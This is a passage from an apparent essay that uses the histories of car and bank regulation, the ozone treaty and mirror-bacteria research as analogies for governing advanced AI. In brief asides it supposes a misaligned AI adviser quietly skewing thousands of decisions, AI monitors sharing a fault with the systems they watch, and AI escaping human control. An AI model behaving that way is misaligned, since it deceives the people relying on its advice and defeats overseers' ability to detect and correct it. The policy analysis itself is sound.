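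Self-driving cars show how much an established regulatory system helps. They are newer than social media, but regulators already had the power to take them off the road, whereas social media companies faced no such regulator when they started. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause the failures of Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Uber's unit had a poor safety culture, and the company had to sell it.

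Practice is only part of the explanation. Australia's age limit took effect 21 years after Facebook opened, while the American car safety laws of 1966 came 58 years after Ford's first Model T. By that measure, governments have been quicker with social media than they were with cars, but they lack a way to find out whether a social media rule works. Once the American government had standards and crash records, it could tell within a few years which safety features saved lives, and it kept those. Practice seems to explain much of why governments are ready to act, while attributing results to particular rules seems to be what lets them improve the rules afterwards. If so, time alone will not make social media regulation as effective as car regulation.

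Harm can be traced to its cause without an obvious injury, as when scientists linked the thinning of the ozone layer to particular chemicals, but this requires independent measurements and someone with a reason to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If a misaligned robot injured a warehouse worker, there would be an incident to investigate. If an AI adviser slightly favoured the wrong choices in thousands of offices, each decision would look reasonable and the records would belong to the companies involved. The gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to trace, because it might have no identifiable victims.

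## Banks before and after 2008

Financial crashes are obvious without careful study. The United States had several between 1987 and 2002, and the economy recovered so well each time that leading central bankers came to prefer cleaning up after crashes to trying to prevent them. That approach failed in 2008, and governments had to rescue much of the Western banking system.

### Cleaning up afterwards

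An asset bubble forms when buyers push the price of shares, houses or other assets far above what the income from them can justify. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, from 1987 to 2006, did not think it was his job to burst one. In *Economic volatility*, Greenspan (2002) argued that nobody can be sure a bubble exists until it bursts. He reasoned that if a central bank could reliably spot one, investors could too, and the bubble would probably never form.

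Greenspan also thought that stopping a bubble would do too much harm. A central bank's main tool is the short-term interest rate, and raising it makes borrowing more expensive for everyone, including businesses unconnected to the bubble. The Fed had raised its rate by more than three percentage points in the year to February 1989, by three points in the year from February 1994, and by one and a half between mid-1999 and May 2000. Each time, share prices kept rising or soon began to rise again. He concluded that only an increase sharp enough to cause a serious downturn would work, and the Fed wanted to avoid a downturn. He preferred policies "to mitigate the fallout when it occurs".

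The doctrine left some room for prevention. An October speech (Federal Reserve, 2002) listed bank supervision and financial regulation among the ways to make a crisis less likely, although it put low inflation and steady growth first.

Three episodes seemed to prove Greenspan right. On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth. The Fed promised to supply as much money as the markets needed, prices soon stabilised, and the crash had little effect on the wider economy. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debts and LTCM, a large investment fund, collapsed. The Fed cut interest rates three times that autumn, and the American boom continued. The largest test came when the bubble in technology shares burst in 2000 and the terrorist attacks of September 2001 followed. By September 2002 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost nearly half its value, according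 to the Congressional Research Service's *Asset Bubbles*, but the recession was mild.

The Princeton economists Blinder and Reis (2005) reviewed Greenspan's record in *Understanding the Greenspan Standard* and endorsed his strategy, which they called "mop up after". They pointed out that the fall in share prices after 2000 had destroyed about $8 trillion of wealth, yet no sizeable bank had failed. They asked why, if cleaning up had worked after the biggest bubble in history, it would not work after smaller ones.

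Their best argument was about false alarms. In December 1996, when the Dow Jones index of share prices stood at around 6,400, Greenspan first suggested that investors were irrationally exuberant. The index stayed above that level even at the bottom of the later crash. If the Fed had raised interest rates in 1996 to burst the supposed bubble, it might have sacrificed years of growth for nothing.

Blinder and Reis also drew up an imaginary table of the risks facing the Fed in the spring of 2005. They rated the risk in the banking sector as low and stable, and the Fed's management of it as strong.

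### A smaller loss that did more damage

The crisis began with subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. Americans owed more than $1 trillion on them. Even if every one had become worthless, the loss would have been only about an eighth of what shareholders lost after 2000. Bernanke (2010), who succeeded Greenspan at the Fed, told the official inquiry that the world's stock markets often gain or lose more in a day than the total subprime losses up to then.

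The difference was who bore the loss and whose money they had used. Most people who owned technology shares had bought them with their own savings, so when the price fell they were poorer but not in debt. Buyers of houses and mortgage investments had largely used borrowed money. Frederic Mishkin, a former Fed governor, described the resulting cycle in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *How Should Central Banks Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?* (2011). Easy loans raise house prices, and higher prices make lenders less worried about whether borrowers can repay, so they lend more. When prices fall, loans go bad, banks lend less, fewer people can buy, and prices fall further.

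Much of this risk built up where regulators were not looking. Lenders sold their mortgages to firms that combined thousands of them into securities, and other firms combined those securities into new ones. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, calculated that an investor would have had to read more than a billion pages to fully understand one of the most complicated products. Many of the investments belonged to "shadow banks", which did the work of banks without being regulated as banks. The usual warning signs were also absent. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before the bank's lenders lose anything. According to Bernanke, the largest American banks had slightly more capital relative to their assets in 2006 than in 2001, although its quality had declined.

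Spreading risk in this way was supposed to make the system safer. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund observed a growing recognition that this spreading of risk had "helped make the banking and overall financial system more resilient" (quoted in Haldane, 2012).

### How the banks became alike

Andrew Haldane, then head of financial stability at the Bank of England, argued that the banks had made themselves alike by trying to be safe. Each wanted a wide range of investments, so they all ended up with much the same ones. Suppose, for example, that there are ten banks and ten regions, and each region has an independent 10% chance of a slump in any year. A slump destroys 10% of the value of the region's loans, and a bank fails if its loans lose more than 3% of their value.

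If each bank lends in only one region, each has a 10% chance of failing each year. On average one bank fails every year, but the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If each bank instead lends equally in all ten regions, a slump in one region costs it only 1% of its loans. It then fails only if at least four regions slump in the same year, which has about a 1.3% chance of happening. Every bank is much safer than before, but if one fails, all ten fail.

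Supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time, which would lead them to prefer the second arrangement. Haldane found that the returns of banks, insurers and hedge funds moved almost in step between 2004 and 2007, with an average correlation above 0.9. He said finance had become "a monoculture".

The real slumps were also linked. The US Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that mortgage securities were built on the assumption that successful loans in one region would make up for losses in another. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. Big banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which had kept the securities they believed to be the safest, were among those that lost the most.

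### How the protections failed together

Banks and investors thought they had several protections against a fall in house prices. One was the credit rating, a judgment by an agency such as Moody's of how likely a security is to pay out. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Many of its ratings depended on the same assumption about regional losses. In July 2007 the agencies began to downgrade the securities in huge numbers. A Senate panel called these downgrades the immediate trigger of the crisis, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Panel*.

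Insurance also failed. AIG, an American insurer, sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to compensate the buyer if a security did not pay. An insurer can cover many houses against fire because they rarely all burn at once, but AIG had insured securities that would all fail for the same reason. Bernanke told the inquiry that AIG had neither hedged these risks nor set aside enough capital to cover them. The inquiry also blamed deregulation, which had barred state insurance regulators from supervising the contracts, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

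The third protection was the ability to borrow. Shadow banks and some large banks paid for long-term investments with loans lasting days or weeks, and expected to replace each loan when it came due. On 30 July 2007 the German bank IKB announced that it needed a rescue because a fund it sponsored could no longer replace its loans. None of the fund's securities was in default, and only some were connected to subprime mortgages. But its lenders feared downgrades and found it easier to withdraw than to check whether their fears were justified. In August, American lending of this kind shrank by almost $200 billion.

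A bank that cannot borrow has to sell what it owns. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of investments, bought with $5 billion of its own capital and $95 billion of borrowed money. Its lenders limit its investments to 20 times its capital. If the investments lose 2% of their value, the bank has $98 billion of investments and $3 billion of capital. It can now hold only $60 billion of investments, so it must sell $38 billion. One bank could probably find buyers. But if many banks own the same securities and have to sell at the same time, the price falls again, and each of them has to sell even more.

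In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. People believed it was involved in about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, and nobody knew who would lose how much. Haldane notes that net payments eventually came to only about $5 billion. By then banks had stopped lending to one another, and investors had begun pulling money out of money market funds, which many people treated like bank accounts.

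Ratings, insurance and short-term loans all relied on house prices not falling everywhere at once, so having three seemingly separate layers of defence did little good. Extra AI monitors would likewise do little good if they shared a fault with the system they were monitoring.

### The cost of the crisis

American output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. Within months of Lehman's collapse, the IMF cut its forecast of world growth for 2009 by more than five percentage points. GAO reported in 2013 that estimates of the total American output loss ranged from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. The estimates vary so much because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without the crisis.

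By Haldane's count, governments and central banks had promised the financial system more than £5 trillion in loans, capital and guarantees by April 2009. The final cost to taxpayers was far smaller, because banks repaid most of the loans and governments never paid out on most of the guarantees. Over 90% of the support went to 145 institutions, according to Finextra's *From facebook friends to Al'Qaeda* (2010).

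Recoveries from financial crises are also slow. Mishkin cites a study of 15 severe crises. In the decade after them, growth was typically about one percentage point lower, and unemployment in rich countries was about five points higher. Governments also had to borrow heavily, which left them less able to deal with another shock.

### Whether anyone could have prevented it

The doctrine's critics had warned that repeated clean-ups would cause trouble. White (2009), in *Should Monetary Policy “Lean or Clean”?*, listed the downturns the Fed had cut interest rates to limit: 1987, 1990–91, 1998, 2001–04 and 2007. The Fed had not raised rates to restrain credit booms, so each recovery began with more debt than the one before. Economists called raising rates in a boom "leaning", short for "leaning against the wind".

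Even Greenspan noticed a version of this problem, writing in a footnote to his 2002 speech that the harmlessness of the 1987 crash seemed to have contributed to the later rise in share prices. Mishkin adds that a central bank rescues the markets only when many firms are in trouble at once. On this account, successful cleanups gave banks a reason to make the same bets as their rivals, because they could then expect help if those bets failed, whereas a bank that made an unusual mistake might have to fail alone.

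William Dudley, who became head of the New York Fed in 2009, said that many people had identified the housing boom by 2005 (Mother Jones, *Pricking Bubbles*, 2009). Fed policymakers spent an afternoon in June 2005 debating whether to respond to it (Kuttner, 2011). But people could know that houses were overpriced without knowing that a fall in prices would bring down AIG.

It is also doubtful that higher interest rates would have been enough. In *Monetary Policy After the Fall*, Blinder (2010) discussed estimates that they would have made the housing bubbles in the United States and Britain only slightly smaller. He still favoured cleaning up after a bubble in shares, but he now wanted central banks to intervene early when people were borrowing to buy, mainly by supervising the lenders. Bank supervisors can see when lenders are relaxing their standards, but they know no more than anyone else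 about the right price of a share. In *Monetary Policy, Bubbles, and the Knowledge Problem*, the economist Adam Posen remained sceptical of raising rates to prevent bubbles.

The Fed had a more precise tool in its regulatory powers, which it could have used to restrict the worst mortgages without deciding whether there was a bubble. Greenspan turned down advice to use them from Ned Gramlich, a fellow Fed governor, and others, according to Equitable Growth's *Alan Greenspan Misjudged the Risks in the Mid-2000s*. Bernanke later called the failure to crack down on predatory lending the Fed's "most severe failure" in the crisis (Barr 2010, *Bernanke rues Fed’s subprime failure*).

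Nobody had assembled the tools for a clean-up of this size either, despite the policy of cleaning up afterwards. According to Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, the inquiry concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that the government was "ill prepared" for it. In normal times the Fed could lend only to ordinary banks, so it could not help the shadow banks directly until the crisis was well under way.

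### What replaced the doctrine

By 2009 central bankers broadly agreed that better regulation should be the first line of defence, according to the Bank of Canada's *Some Considerations on Using Monetary Policy to Stabilize Economic Activity* (2009). The new rules combined prevention with ways of absorbing losses.

Limits on lending are the most clearly preventive measures. Since 2014 American mortgage lenders have had to check that borrowers can repay. In the same year the Bank of England told lenders to limit loans of 4.5 or more times the borrower's income to 15% of their new mortgages. These rules prevent some bad loans, whatever happens to house prices.

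Capital requirements mainly help banks absorb losses. Basel III, a 2010 international agreement, requires banks to have common equity (money from shareholders and retained profits) worth at least 7% of their assets, with safer assets counted for less. The previous minimum was 2%, and the largest banks now need more than 7%. The imaginary bank that had to sell $38 billion of investments would not have had to sell any if it had started with $10 billion of capital. Higher capital may also prevent some losses, because shareholders with more to lose have more reason to be careful.

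Basel III also addressed the runs of 2007 and 2008. It requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last through 30 days of heavy withdrawals, which gives them and their regulators time to act. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Fed wider supervisory powers and moved many credit default swaps to central clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and require both to put up money in advance.

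In a stress test, supervisors imagine a severe recession and calculate how much each bank would lose. The Fed first did this for the 19 largest American banks in early 2009, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Publishing the results helped restore confidence, because investors could now tell the stronger banks from the weaker ones. Later tests applied the same hypothetical shock to all the large banks, so supervisors could see whether they would lose money together. The common equity of the largest American banks rose from about 5.5% of risk-adjusted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by 2017.

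### March 2020 and the failures of 2023

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first severe test of these rules. In the spring of 2020 American unemployment rose above 14%, higher than its peak after the 2008 crisis, yet no large bank failed. Companies drew heavily on their credit lines, and the banks were able to lend them the money.

However, governments helped the banks by paying wages and supporting companies, which meant that far fewer borrowers defaulted than in a normal recession of that depth. The parts of the financial system outside the new bank rules did worse. Investors pulled out of money market funds that lent to companies, much as they had in 2008, and the Fed had to support the funds again. They sold US government bonds so fast that the market stopped working properly, and the Fed bought more than $1 trillion of them by mid-April. Stricter bank regulation had also encouraged some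 risky lending to move outside the banks.

The failures of 2023 came from a risk the tests had neglected. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had put much of its money into long-term bonds backed by the US government. These bonds are very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its value if new bonds start to pay 4%. By the end of 2022, the bank's unrecognised losses were almost as large as its capital.

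On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion. They tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. Many customers knew one another and could move their money by phone, so the run took hours instead of weeks. Signature Bank failed two days after the closure, and First Republic failed in May. The three banks had held more than $500 billion in assets.

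Regulators again had to improvise. They guaranteed every deposit at the first two banks, including those above the insurance limit, and the Fed lent to other banks against their bonds as if the bonds had not lost value. In Switzerland the government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, which had met its capital requirements but could not stop its customers from leaving.

In its review, the Fed mainly blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers, but also slow supervision and a decision by Congress and the Fed in 2018 and 2019 to relax the rules for banks of its size. The bank had not yet undergone a Fed stress test. It might well have passed one, because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling. Still, no wider collapse or recession followed, a much better result than in 2008.

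Regulators have since moved towards looser rules. In 2023 American agencies proposed to raise the capital requirements of large banks by an estimated 16%, but they dropped the plan after the banks campaigned against it. In November 2025 they relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow. In December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14% to 13% of risk-adjusted assets. It had already given individual lenders more freedom to make large mortgages. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models and scenarios for comment in advance. This would make the tests fairer and might expose mistakes in them, but it would also let banks arrange their investments to pass.

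### What the recoveries proved

The recoveries before 2008 were weak evidence that the next one would go well. If cleaning up after a crash had a 20% chance of failing, three successes in a row would still happen about half the time. The three crashes were also mostly falls in share prices, which did little damage to banks. Haldane concluded that a long calm, in which small shocks reach only the edges of a network, gives little assurance about what will happen when a shock reaches the centre. Similarly, an AI system's record on minor tasks is weak evidence of how it will perform on major ones.

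The other reading is that resilience worked in the end. American output was back at its 2007 level by 2011, although unemployment took until late 2015 to return to 5%, its rate when the recession began. Regulators learned what had gone wrong and changed the rules, and the banking system was stronger by the time of the pandemic. They could do this because the crisis left governments and central banks able to act, unlike the loss of control that people fear from misaligned AI.

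But the recovery depended on institutions that could still borrow or create money when nobody trusted the banks, and whose survival did not depend on house prices. The protections that banks had arranged among themselves did not bring it about. The damage was worse where a government could not easily borrow or create money. Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts in September 2008, and two years later the cost of rescuing them forced it to seek a bailout.

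## CFCs and the ozone layer

Regulators rewrote the banking rules after a visible collapse, but when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974, nobody had measured any harm from them. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use at home but also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere would destroy them. Molina and Rowland predicted that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine.

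The stratosphere contains the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorine destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle. One atom may destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Modest amounts of CFCs could therefore do a lot of damage, although no single spray can made a noticeable difference.

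### From a prediction to a treaty

Governments first restricted CFCs in spray cans, because manufacturers could easily switch to another propellant. The United States banned them in most sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. They acted on theory and laboratory work, before anyone had detected thinning of the ozone layer. But the bans covered one use in a few countries, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was growing again.

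In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their research station had fallen by about a third. NASA's satellites had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. Most scientists had expected CFCs to thin the layer by a few per cent over many decades. Antarctica was different because, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, a ring of strong winds traps extremely cold air over the continent in winter, and clouds that form in this air amplify the destruction of ozone. Chlorine had built up gradually, but the damage above Antarctica appeared within about ten years.

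Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating. But members also agreed to review the science regularly, and they could vote for faster cuts in chemicals the protocol already covered without every country having to ratify a new treaty.

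They soon needed this procedure. In 1991 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by 4% to 5% in 12 years, more than the 1% to 3% found in earlier studies. He expected 200,000 more American deaths from skin cancer over the next 50 years than the agency had forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*. Members had agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. The Montreal Protocol is an example of prevention at the source, but its members reached adequate limits by adapting.

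### Hats, sunglasses and sunscreen

During the negotiations, newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the American Interior Secretary, preferred a different kind of adaptation. He had apparently told a cabinet council in May 1987 that people could protect themselves from the extra radiation with hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. Time's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* reported that he had recommended against signing an international agreement and suggested these measures instead.

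Hodel's exact words are uncertain, because the accounts of the meeting came from other people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, he was urging a public awareness campaign as one possible alternative to curbing CFCs. His spokesman did not know Hodel's wording but did not deny that the idea stressed personal protection. He said Hodel wanted the president to have several options. An aide added that a policy of regulation alone would conflict with Reagan's preference for less regulation. Hodel's office therefore confirmed that he had raised adaptation as an option, but not that he wanted it to be the whole policy. A White House official called the idea "not a serious option", and Reagan supported the treaty.

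David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, answered Hodel at a press conference. "Animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses," he said. Like seat belts, sunscreen helps only the people who use it. It does protect against a small increase in radiation, and people still benefit from it under today's slightly thinner ozone layer.

### Why waiting would have failed

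CFCs stay in the atmosphere too long for people to wait until harm appears and then correct its cause. CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, stays there for roughly 100 years on average, so about 1% of it breaks down each year. If emissions have been growing by 3% a year for a long time, the amount in the air also grows by 3% a year, which means each year's emissions equal about 4% of what is already there. To keep the amount from growing, people would have to cut emissions by about three quarters. If they stopped all emissions at once, about 61% of the gas would still be in the air 50 years later.

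CFCs leak from old refrigerators and foam for decades, and skin cancer often develops decades after the exposure that caused it. If a government had waited for cancer rates to rise before acting, the rise would have come from emissions long before, and decades of worse damage would already have been on the way.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate a world in which nobody regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Large losses at the poles lasted all year instead of one season. By 2060 the summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live. The Los Angeles Times quoted a widely accepted estimate that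 each 1% loss of ozone would cause 20,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. If that held for larger losses, a 17% loss would mean 340,000 more cases a year.

Some of the simulated losses were sudden. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053 and then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. Rising air had slowly cooled the region until the fast reactions seen over Antarctica could start there too. Anyone monitoring ozone there would have had more than seventy years of reassuring measurements before the collapse.

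The simulation makes the unlikely assumption that nobody would have reacted for almost a century, and the exact date of the tropical collapse depends on one model. But a late reaction would not have saved the ozone layer quickly, because the chemicals would already have been in the air.

### Forty years of recovery

The same delay makes recovery slow. By 2021, global consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen to 1.35% of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*. Yet *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that in 2017–2020 the ozone layer outside the polar regions was still 2% thinner than its 1964–1980 average and had been thickening by only about 0.3% a decade.

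The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere. NOAA and NASA expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

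The state of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. At the hole's worst point in 2025, ozone loss was over 25% smaller than the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the winds around Antarctica were unusually strong. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Without long records and a good model of the weather, someone could have concluded in 2025 that the problem was nearly over and in 2026 that the treaty had failed.

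### What made the treaty enforceable

Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it had. It succeeded partly because only a few chemical companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont accounted for about a quarter of world output. Regulators could therefore deal with the producers instead of millions of refrigerator owners.

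Those producers also expected to sell the replacements. DuPont had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty became more likely. By May 1987 the major manufacturers supported an international phase-out. They didn't yet have substitutes for every use, but they knew that chemicals with less chlorine, or none, would do less harm. They also knew that a treaty would guarantee customers for the substitutes.

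The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them such as refrigerators, from countries that had not joined. Poorer countries objected that they would have to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. They received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund to help them change their factories. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects. China and India joined only after members had agreed to set up the fund. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

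Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

### The hidden CFC-11

Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the reports. Stations around the world measure how much of each gas is in the air. If scientists know how quickly a gas breaks down, they can use the yearly change in its amount to calculate how much people are emitting.

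In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a gas once commonly used to make foam, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Countries were reporting almost no production, so the decline should not have slowed. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, more than leaks from old equipment could easily explain.

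Scientists later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

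Independent measurement caught the cheating that official reporting missed, but it took about six years. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that ten years of such production would delay the hole's disappearance by a few years, while 67,000 tonnes a year for much longer would delay it by well over a decade. A secret project to build superintelligence might need to succeed only once, so inspectors might not have six years to find it.

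Legal emissions have been harder to deal with. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that this use had grown by 163% between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6% now escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by roughly seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* reports that old refrigerators and foam may add a delay of up to six years, because the treaty restricts making CFCs but not releasing them.

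### How far AI resembles CFCs

Gradual disempowerment, like the build-up of CFCs, would come from many small steps that people might not be able to reverse quickly once they noticed the effects. The comparison isn't exact, because chemistry determines how long CFCs last in the atmosphere, whereas people can in principle stop relying on an AI system, though this would become harder over time.

The small number of AI producers seems to favour prevention. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and the advanced chips they need come from very few factories, so governments could deny chips to a country that refused to join an agreement. But that number is likely to grow as training gets cheaper, and people can copy an open-weight model over the internet, which they could not do with a CFC plant.

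Measurement is the greater difficulty. Inspectors could count chips and monitor large data centres, as the proposed AI agreements require, but a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. A limit on tonnes of CFC-11 does not weaken in this way, because a tonne does the same damage whoever makes it and in whatever year. Air samples can reveal secret CFC production but not a secret training run, and no instrument measures a model's goals or people's influence as satellites measure the ozone layer.

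Substitutes were possible for CFCs because customers wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. With AI, customers pay for the capability, which is also what makes a misaligned system dangerous. Narrower tools could replace general systems for some purposes, such as reading medical scans. The closest equivalent to a new refrigerant would be an equally capable system with reliably good goals, which depends on solving alignment. DuPont's return to research in 1986 suggests that a credible limit could push companies to look harder for a substitute. Its chemists had an easier task, though, because they could test in a laboratory whether a new gas would harm ozone.

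Stopping AI development would also mean giving up much larger benefits than phasing out CFCs did. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. The country would have gained even if no other country had cut CFCs. A country that stopped developing AI while others continued would give up economic growth and perhaps military advantage.

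Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this history and still reject the comparison. Negotiators in 1987 had a mechanism that chemists could reproduce in the laboratory and an ozone hole that instruments could measure. Researchers have no comparable evidence that more capable AI would escape human control. The spray-can bans of 1978 are a closer precedent because they came before anyone had observed ozone loss, but they required little sacrifice. Biologists who oppose creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, are asking their colleagues to give up more.

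## Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has created one, and in 2024 a group of biologists argued against doing so.

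They were worried because living things mostly recognise molecules by their shape. An enzyme fits the molecule it acts on as a right-hand glove fits a right hand, and it usually can't act on the mirror image. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies cannot use it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Other living things might have just as much trouble attacking a mirror bacterium.

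### A warning from people who had wanted to build one

Scientists had noticed this danger by 1992, when a group wrote in *Science* that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Research funders still treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project that aimed to design and safely use them.

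The first thorough assessment of the risks came in December 2024, when 38 scientists working in nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They included experts in synthetic biology, immunology, plant science and ecology. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group had two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had spent years working towards mirror bacteria, and most had doubted at first that the danger was serious. Scientists have little reason to exaggerate the risks of their own research, which makes the warning more credible, although their analysis could still be wrong.

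Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. The usual estimate is 10 to 30 years, at a cost of about half a billion dollars according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

The group mainly asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, or any other mirror organism, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one, an approach Marchant and Stevens called precaution. The group wanted authorities not to permit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and funders to declare that they would not support it. It also proposed controls on a few components such a project would need, and asked governments to consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image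 ingredients, much as suppliers screen DNA orders. It did not ask for new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

### Examining the defences one by one

The group's case depends on showing that the defences that normally stop a dangerous microbe would not be enough. It examined them separately.

**Immune systems.** Immune cells recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, individual mirror proteins were hard for the body to cut into the fragments that alert other immune cells, and they did not reliably provoke antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer that a whole mirror bacterium would provoke a much weaker response than an ordinary one. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria,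 even one with no special ability to cause disease might multiply until it killed its host. The researchers expect similar problems in animals and plants, although scientists know less about immunity in plants and invertebrates.

This is the most disputed part of the assessment. Some researchers point out that glycans, the sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, already occur in both mirror-image forms across different species, so immune systems might recognise some mirror versions. British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules could make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. But Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria might not need the specialised molecules that ordinary germs use to infect a particular host. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of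 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that scientists should test immune recognition next. They could do so without making anything that brings mirror life closer.

**Predators and viruses.** Outside the body, viruses called phages kill bacteria, and single-celled creatures such as amoebae eat them. Phages depend on the bacterium's machinery to reproduce, so ordinary phages could not infect a mirror bacterium. Many predators might be unable to digest one, and most of the antibiotics that microbes release against their competitors might have no effect. Mirror bacteria could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary life produces. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that there may be enough of them to keep mirror bacteria alive.

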